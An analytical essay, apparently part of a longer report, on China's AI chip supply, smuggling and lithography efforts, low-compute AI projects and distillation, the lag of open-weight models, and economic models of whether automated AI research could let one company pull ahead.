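- 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory;
- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

Only the last group, which accounts for 16% of the chips, comes close to a self-sufficient version of what Nvidia sells. If Huawei could use no other memory, its compute output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

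Epoch AI splits this gap into two parts. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which makes the total gap nearly 200-fold. For 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and about 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a total gap of about 100-fold. China can shrink the memory gap by building more factories of a kind it already has, but it falls further behind in compute per gigabyte because better processors need lithography machines it can't buy.

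SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet lithography, so it has to print some layers several times to make the patterns fine enough. Each extra printing takes time and adds a chance of error. Huawei has reduced its processor pieces from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², probably because a smaller share of the large ones worked. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone example, this would raise the share that work from 18% to 35%.

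Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, and it plans systems with 8,192. This can work well for some jobs, but chips that are far apart exchange data more slowly. One result is a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where builders began clearing land in October 2023. By August 2026 it had three working buildings with chips equal to 81,000 H100s, at a cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which is based partly on satellite pictures of cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China's total can't be judged from this comparison, because Horinger holds only about as much compute as Huawei makes in five weeks.

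### Chips that crossed the border anyway

Because of smuggling, China is less cut off from foreign AI chips than it would be under the export rules alone. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of the range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

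Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two estimates. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false accusations and undetected cases. With a median assumption that investigators detect a quarter of the trade, this gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

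An earlier model by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its dealer calculation on the CNAS model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of diversion, but Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told lawmakers that it is a fact, Quartz reported. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found some of it in China's own records, which show universities and institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months.

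### China's lithography machines

A 180-ton extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine is hard to smuggle, so China is trying to build one. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip.

Former ASML engineers built the machine by working out how ASML's machines operate. Recruits received false names and identity cards, and the government's wider campaign for foreign-trained chip experts offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The builders took parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk. The optics have been the hardest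 part to replace, because the project has struggled to get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

The project is more like the Soviet atomic bomb program than the Manhattan Project, to which people close to it compared it, because its engineers already know that the machine works and some of them helped to build ASML's. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips. If China takes half as long, it will reach that stage in 2034.

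Since then, most of the visible progress has been with older technology. In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began producing immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water to get finer patterns. Potkin reports in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Her source said the machines were still far from matching ASML's. ASML's sales to China, mainly of older machines, made up about 16% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

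These domestically built machines may also contain foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Even behind a trade barrier, someone has to coordinate thousands of specialised firms. The Financial Times report describes Huawei as the effort's project manager, which invests in suppliers and gets factories to try their machines.

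WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography. That month a start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source without switching it on. The company said the source produced more than 15 watts and had 90% Chinese components. ASML was using sources of about 250 watts by 2019. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, Langdao seems to have measured its light at the plasma, before any mirrors collect it, so the useful output would be even lower.

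Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that China's announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls were pointless. But these experts were judging what China had chosen to show, and the Shenzhen project is secret. China seems more likely to succeed in the early or mid-2030s than in 2028 or never.

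### How much the controls explain

Huawei's 4% is a poor measure of the controls' effect. Without them, Chinese companies would probably have bought more from Nvidia, and Huawei might have sold fewer chips. Nobody can observe what would have happened in China without the controls, and several other things changed at the same time.

Besides smuggling chips, Chinese companies rent them abroad, and both practices hide some of the effects of being cut off from foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips provide about a fifth of these companies' compute. About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. State money also keeps open factories that might otherwise fail, so output figures alone don't show how much self-sufficiency costs.

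Other changes make the controls look more effective than they were. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the American government announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China. But the Chinese government told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their foreign operations, while the H200s came with a condition that they be used only inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia considers itself "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market. By then China's isolation was partly its own choice, perhaps because a protected market gives Huawei customers to learn from.

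The test has also been short so far. The ban on advanced AI chips is four years old and the ban on memory is less than two, while a new chip factory takes several years to build and equip. China still has some foreign parts and has not finished most of the factories that would make replacements.

Forecasters disagree about China's progress in making its own AI chips. *Escape Velocity*, from the consultancy Futurum, expects China's processors to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. It notes that Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in one quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It calculates that even if China's memory production rises 18-fold in four years, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most about a fifth of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch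 AI's forecast seems better founded, because Huawei earned some of the revenue Futurum cites with processors and memory from abroad, and its sales can grow even as it falls further behind Nvidia, if Nvidia is growing too.

China has about a sixth of the world's people, a huge electronics industry and determined leaders, yet it still cannot make a leading AI chip. A company that wanted to make all its own inputs would do much worse, which counts against the view that one group will break away from the rest. But the Chinese case also gives that view some support, because it shows that a firm with good suppliers can keep a lead for years even when a rich and determined rival wants to end it. Nvidia is about four years ahead of Huawei, though it owes a good part of this lead to TSMC, ASML and the American government, all of which could withdraw their help.

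The United States and China can each cut off supplies the other needs. Epoch AI traced chips through both economies to model a fall in Taiwan's output or a halt in trade between the two countries, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But China also dominates the supply of magnets and batteries, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that this is enough to disrupt American plans for robots and self-driving vehicles. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* recounts that after China stopped shipping rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States in 2025, the American commerce secretary said that resuming Nvidia's sales was part of the deal to get them back.

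Many of the open-weight models that trail the frontier by only months are Chinese, so a four-year lead in chips does not produce a four-year lead in AI. Rhodium Group thinks the chip shortage is a large part of why China has concentrated on cheap models that come close to the best. A developer with too few chips has a strong reason to find methods that need less compute, and once it publishes them, developers with plenty of chips can use them too.

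## What small AI teams have achieved with little compute

In 2012, a program trained on two gaming cards in a student's bedroom won the leading contest in image recognition. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the program, now called AlexNet, with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the computer was in his parents' house, and he spent about a year adjusting and retraining the program. With five guesses allowed per photograph, AlexNet got 15.3% of the photographs wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

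Three people created AlexNet, although its general design dated from the 1980s and a Swiss laboratory had already trained similar networks on graphics chips. They also relied on much larger efforts. Nvidia had spent years on CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for calculations other than drawing. Fei-Fei Li's team had paid online workers to label the 14 million pictures in the ImageNet collection by hand, as Jikguard's *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all* recounts.

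The lead lasted about a year. Most of the strongest entries in the 2013 contest used the same kind of network. Google also bought the three men's company. By 2019, better methods had cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, so Krizhevsky's run of five or six days would have taken about three hours on the same two cards.

AlexNet, a frontier system in 2012, was trained on hardware that fitted in a bedroom, using about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual estimate. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a billion times as much.

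### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known recent case of cheap AI is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 by a Chinese company owned by people behind the hedge fund High-Flyer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export controls. Nearly all of the chip time went on *pretraining*, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words).

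DeepSeek's report says that its cost figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the machines. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $51 million at $25,000 each. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an American institute's open model, cites DeepSeek's figure to show how a single price can mislead. The Olmo team had to repeat parts of the training to find good settings, test the model between stages and wait while the cluster was unstable.

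DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's size and data and predicted 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. Other open models took similar amounts. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 6 million hours on a newer chip for the Swiss model Apertus. DeepSeek was efficient, but its GPU use was within the normal range. Its training run would have taken about 1,100 years on a single gaming card.

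In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the central step was to give the pretrained version of V3 problems with checkable answers and reward it for correct final answers, without showing it how people reason. Its score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to figures in an earlier version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the two main training runs and data preparation took about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of training V3 and of trial runs on smaller models.

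DeepSeek's methods came from several places. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with its o1-preview model that training a model to reason at length works, but kept the details secret. DeepSeek found a way to do it and published the method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 17 innovations in V3's pretraining and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. That count may overstate DeepSeek's share, since companies tend to cite their own work.

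By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out six to seven months earlier. R1 scored higher than o1-preview on several tests 4.3 months after o1-preview appeared. Neither model took the lead in AI, but they showed that a company outside the United States could build such models. DeepSeek was still much larger than a garage operation, with about 200 authors on the R1 paper and 2,048 data-centre chips.

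### Four projects that cost less than a car

Other teams have worked on budgets that an individual could afford. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a finished Alibaba model a little more training on 1,000 questions with worked answers. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their program could insert the word "Wait", which often made it check its work.

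In 2024 Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, started the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It is named after the program it grew out of. Competitors use eight H100 GPUs and train until the model predicts web text to a fixed standard. The starting recipe, by Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes to match the smallest GPT-2 model of 2019.

Two more projects tackled ARC-AGI, a series of tests made of visual puzzles. A solver sees a few coloured grids and how each one changes, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory described her Tiny Recursive Model in *Less is More* (2025). The model has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3, and improves its answer by running the same small network repeatedly. Johan Land wrote a program that sends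 each puzzle to several commercial models, then compares and combines their attempts. It mainly uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2, along with Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Project | Computing | Direct cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, early 2025 | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | about $20 | 57% on the 2024 AIME |
| NanoGPT record, January 2025 | 8 H100s for 3 minutes | about $1 | the fixed standard, 15 times faster than at the start |
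| Tiny Recursive Model, October 2025 | 4 H100s for two or three days | several hundred dollars | 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Land's system, February 2026 | other companies' models | about $39 a puzzle | 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 |

The costs for the first three assume that an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour.

All four examples are decent evidence that useful ideas can originate in very small groups. The speedrun is probably the best evidence, because one of its ideas later worked at a large scale. Jordan and a few collaborators developed Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Jordan went to work for OpenAI.

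The **inputs** differ a good deal. The Tiny Recursive Model learned from puzzles alone and contains nothing from a large language model, though it simplified a design that a company in Singapore had published a few months before. Land's system could not answer a single puzzle if three American companies closed his accounts. s1 is somewhere in between, since its makers kept a working model that nobody could take back. Its price of about $20 leaves out:

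- **The model it started from.** Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least 140,000 times as much as the s1 run.
- **The teacher.** Google's Gemini wrote the worked answers, and Google has not said what it cost to train.
- **The questions.** The team chose its 1,000 from a pool of 59,000, many of them from olympiads and exams that other people had written.
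- **The alternatives.** Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and was hardly any better, but the team had to try it to find that out.
- **People and tools.** The price covers neither the researchers' salaries nor the free software they used.

None of the four gained a lead that would worry a large company. s1 beat o1-preview on the AIME but was clearly worse at graduate-level science questions, and OpenAI had already announced much better models. When the Tiny Recursive Model appeared, Grok 4 had already scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, twice the smaller model's score, and could also do thousands of other things. Land briefly held the best published score on the same test, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% before the end of the month.

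### Learning from a stronger model

s1's use of Gemini is an example of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The developer collects a set of questions, asks the stronger model (the teacher) to answer them, discards answers that are wrong or unclear, and trains the weaker model (the student) to produce the rest. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or even permission, only enough answers.

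DeepSeek compared distillation with learning from scratch. It trained one 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers and another of the same size with the reward process that had produced R1's reasoning. The first scored 72.6% on the AIME and the second 47.0%. Finding out how to reason took a big model and many failed attempts, but a much smaller model could then learn from R1's finished answers.

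Distillation helps followers more than leaders because a follower can buy examples of the behaviour it wants, while a company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Leaders still use their largest models to train smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They can also train a model on the best of its own answers if a program can check which are right. DeepSeek did this in a loop, using an R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning. But a company that wants a model to do something no model can yet do still has to work out how.

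The leaders can make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, the three companies thought Claude's answers were worth considerable effort to collect, but we don't know how far behind they would be without them.

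### Four months behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four months on average; an earlier estimate of its own was three months. *How far behind are open models* also finds that the gap has grown and was smallest around the release of R1. On a third index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched a score that GPT-5.4 reached 3.4 months earlier.

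These numbers include only the cases where an open model caught up. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could say how long an open model would take to reach 60. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model doing the same, and its average leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet. If one company moved far ahead for good, the measured lag would therefore stay the same for a while, because open models wouldn't reach the new scores. The difference in scores is therefore also useful for detecting a breakaway.

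AI developers behind the frontier have nearly matched leading models with far less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, came within one point of Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index less than five months after Grok 4's release, with about 120 times less training compute by a speculative estimate. The comparison favors DeepSeek because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. GPT-5 scored higher with only 16 times DeepSeek's compute, according to an equally speculative estimate by Epoch AI.

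*How far behind are open models* points out that open models probably lag further behind on real work than any test shows, because the big companies that make closed models have more business customers to learn from. Tests could also overstate the lag, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting firms to run open models, and a badly configured host can lower the score.

### Training on scattered machines

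A group without a data centre could in principle borrow computers all over the internet. As with phones, the difficulty is that the chips normally have to combine their results thousands of times an hour, and home and office connections are too slow for that.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. In their experiments this cut communication between sites about 500-fold with almost no loss of quality. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. In March 2026 another group reported Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could help to train it.

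INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B used a sixth as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth as much as Grok 4. The eightfold growth between the two volunteer runs, over about 16 months, equals 4.7-fold a year, hardly faster than the 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute for notable models. Two runs are too few for a reliable trend, but they don't suggest that volunteers are about to catch up with the frontier.

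These projects also needed powerful equipment. Participants mostly contributed servers with eight data-centre chips each, so training over the internet mainly lets medium-sized owners combine the hardware they have. It helps a small team in a garage little unless the team can persuade many strangers to lend it servers.

### Whether better methods need scale

Small teams would have better prospects if algorithmic progress helped everyone equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, provides the usual estimate of that progress. It found that the compute needed to predict text to a given standard had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. This compounds to about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

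Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency came from. They took a small modern transformer, swapped individual parts for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. If it needed ten times as much, the newer part's gain was 10. Most changes had a gain of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, gave 21.7, but testing all the changes together gave only 7.9, because the improvements partly overlap.

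Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison between the transformer and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. They tested several sizes, with models of up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with size, from 7.9-fold at an easy standard of text prediction to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023 gave an advantage of several hundred-fold. A second improvement that depends on scale was a better rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more text. These two improvements account for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain, counted in doublings.

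| Training compute | Estimated total gain from methods, 2012–2023 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 20-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 3,400-fold |

On these figures, small developers gained less from better methods over that period than from cheaper chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea as a formula. If *T* is training compute and *A* the quality of the methods, capability is

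*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

Suppose a garage has compute *T* = 1 and a firm has *T* = 100. When the quality of methods, *A*, rises from 1 to 100, the firm's capability rises from 100 to 10,000. The garage's capability stays at 1 because it lacks the compute to use the better methods.

One reason for caution is that the extrapolation runs from tiny models to budgets up to a million times larger. Gundlach and colleagues say the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which few people have studied. Ho and colleagues had earlier searched published results for methods that change how performance grows with compute, and found little sign of them. I find the direct comparison between the two designs hard to dismiss, but the exact multiple could easily be wrong.

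*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that methods may also have favoured large scale because researchers with fast-growing budgets looked for ones that would work better with more compute. People with only a few chips might find other methods, such as the one the Tiny Recursive Model uses for its puzzles.

Inventing a method has often taken little compute, even when using it well took a lot. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and added up the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. All the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total and ran on one machine with eight chips. A top gaming card from 2025 could repeat them in under six days.

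Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work, later tests at larger scale, and anything that closed companies kept secret. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing in total, but some of those needed many chips at once. For example, developing ZeRO, a way of splitting a model across machines, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

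The two studies are fairly consistent, since a few people can have the resources to invent something like the transformer even though the largest owners of compute gain most from it. Gundlach and colleagues add that such a method can look unimpressive in a small test, so its inventors may not realise its value. A garage team that wants to keep its discovery secret might therefore have to show it to somebody with a large cluster to learn whether it works.

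### How long one gaming card would take

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. The 3-fold estimate is for predicting text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale of ability and got about 6-fold, with wide uncertainty. Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), estimated how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's score fell, and got 16-fold or 60-fold depending on the data. His figures include the benefits of distillation and better training data, so they describe how quickly followers can catch up.

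Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), objects to treating all this as one steady trend. Some of the progress comes from code that does the same arithmetic faster, and those gains must end once the chips are fully used. Some comes from better data, including other models' answers. New abilities, such as reasoning at length, can't be clearly measured as compute saved. He thinks improvements to the learning method itself, apart from the transformer and a few other changes, account for little of the progress. If he is right, it would be a mistake to extrapolate any of these rates very far into the future.

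With that warning, we can still work out roughly when one card could match a past frontier. A top gaming card does about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a program keeps it 40% busy for a year, it delivers about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁶, like Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, is about 190,000 times too large. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, the card can do the job in a year of running after

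log(190,000) / log(*g*) years.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until one card is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 16 | 4.4 |
| 60 | 3 |

Better cards would shorten the wait. If a given price bought 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, the rate Barnett cites, the first figure would fall from 11 years to about 9. Findings like those of Gundlach and colleagues suggest a longer wait, because a method that saves a lot of compute in a huge run may save less in a small one. The faster rates also depend on the card's owner having stronger models to learn from.

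The calculation estimates when the card could match a 2025 model, not the best model of the time. The owner of a large cluster can use the same improved methods. If they help both equally, the card would stay 190,000 times behind even if the cluster never grew. At a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, the largest runs would be nearly 70 times bigger after three years, the fastest case, and about 5 million times bigger after 11.

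This arithmetic doesn't apply to the single card that Byrnes imagines in *Foom & Doom 1*, because he expects a new kind of AI whose performance rises with compute along a different curve. He points out that transformers and LSTMs already follow different curves. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was smallest in the smallest runs, and the AI he expects would need an enormous advantage on one card.

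## Whether one AI company can pull away from the rest

A company with a huge cluster can run thousands of copies of a finished model and put them to work on the next one, which the owner of one gaming card cannot do. People still direct most of this work. If AI systems could do all of it themselves, each better model would increase the company's research effort, which would then improve the model further. Yudkowsky expected this loop in 2008, though he pictured it happening in a basement rather than in a chain of data centres.

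*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates how fast the world's artificial workforce could grow. The computing available for running models was increasing about 2.5-fold a year, and each machine could do about ten times as much of the same work as a year earlier. Together, these amount to 25-fold growth a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. At that rate, a company whose AI systems did the work of 40 researchers would have the equivalent of 1,000 a year later.

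The tenfold figure is based partly on falling prices, which also reflect cheaper chips and stronger competition. *The Price of Progress* excluded both and found a threefold yearly gain. At that rate, the company would have the equivalent of 300 researchers instead of 1,000, and it would still have to buy 2.5 times as many chips. A loop that runs on software alone would be even slower.

### The condition for acceleration

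The research production function shows when such a loop speeds up. Suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips is fixed. Research effort *L* is then the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, which rises in proportion to the quality of the software, *A*. If we put *A* in place of *L* and let θ absorb the constant, the formula becomes

growth rate of A = θ A^λ A^(φ−1) = θ A^(λ−(1−φ)).

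Growth speeds up as *A* rises if the exponent is positive, that is, if λ is larger than 1−φ. Since *r* = λ/(1−φ), this condition is the same as ***r* > 1**. Each improvement then adds more to the research effort than the rising difficulty takes away. If *r* is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

For example, if 1−φ is 1, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 6 months, 5.2, 4.5 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 46 months. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long, and the tenth takes about 21 months.

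| *r* | Time to 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 35 months | 43 months |

The three cases look fairly similar for the first two years, so early data would not distinguish them well.

Suppose two companies both follow the *r* = 1.2 schedule, but one starts six months after the other. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, its software is 8 times as good as the follower's. When it finishes its fifteenth, its software is 35 times as good, which is like having 35 times as many computers, even though the follower is still exactly six months behind. At *r* = 0.8, the leader's software would be only 21% better after ten doublings. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu,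 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In this example, he is right if *r* is above 1 and the follower can't copy the leader's improvements.

The example leaves out a lot. No software can become infinitely good, so *r* must eventually fall. People still do much of the research. A new model takes months to train, however clever its designers are. The formula also treats a large number of mediocre researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. With 1−φ set to 1, an *r* of 1.2 means that λ is 1.2, so twice as many researchers would get more than twice as much done. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and *r* still at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 55 months.

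Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects mainly to the idea that accelerating growth would last. A model published in 1960 fitted the history of world population well but projected that the population, now about 8.3 billion, would become infinite in 2026. He also argues that research gets harder in nearly every field. For each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s.

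But research can get harder even when *r* is above 1. One of Thorstad's examples is Moore's law, yet *r* for chips was about 5. If chips could have designed their successors with those returns, progress would have accelerated. Population is the better example for his argument because it had a real feedback loop that weakened. Even so, a company could leave its rivals behind without endless acceleration. In the example above, fifteen doublings produced a 35-fold advantage, and growth could flatten after that.

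### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated that *r* is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central value of 1.2 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They guessed that once AI took over the research, there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

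In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these with his own estimate and two others, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
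| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so they allow for both acceleration and slowdown.

Tadepalli doubts that one number can describe how much AI helps with research. The usual formula implies that enough first-year computing students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. He therefore separates *efficiency*, which is how much work a given amount of computing does on tasks AI can already perform, from *capability*, which is the share of research tasks it can perform. He shows that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still have to do limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves,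 the company spreads the same computing over more tasks without gaining any more workers.

His model puts a ceiling on how much AI can help. If AI can perform a share α of the tasks, and it has unlimited computing for them, research effort can be at most

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could achieve alone. Here σ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and the ceiling is tenfold. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 the ceiling is about 370-fold, though a company with limited computing would not get near it.

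To measure capability, Tadepalli used the *time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software rather than more computing. He calculated from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

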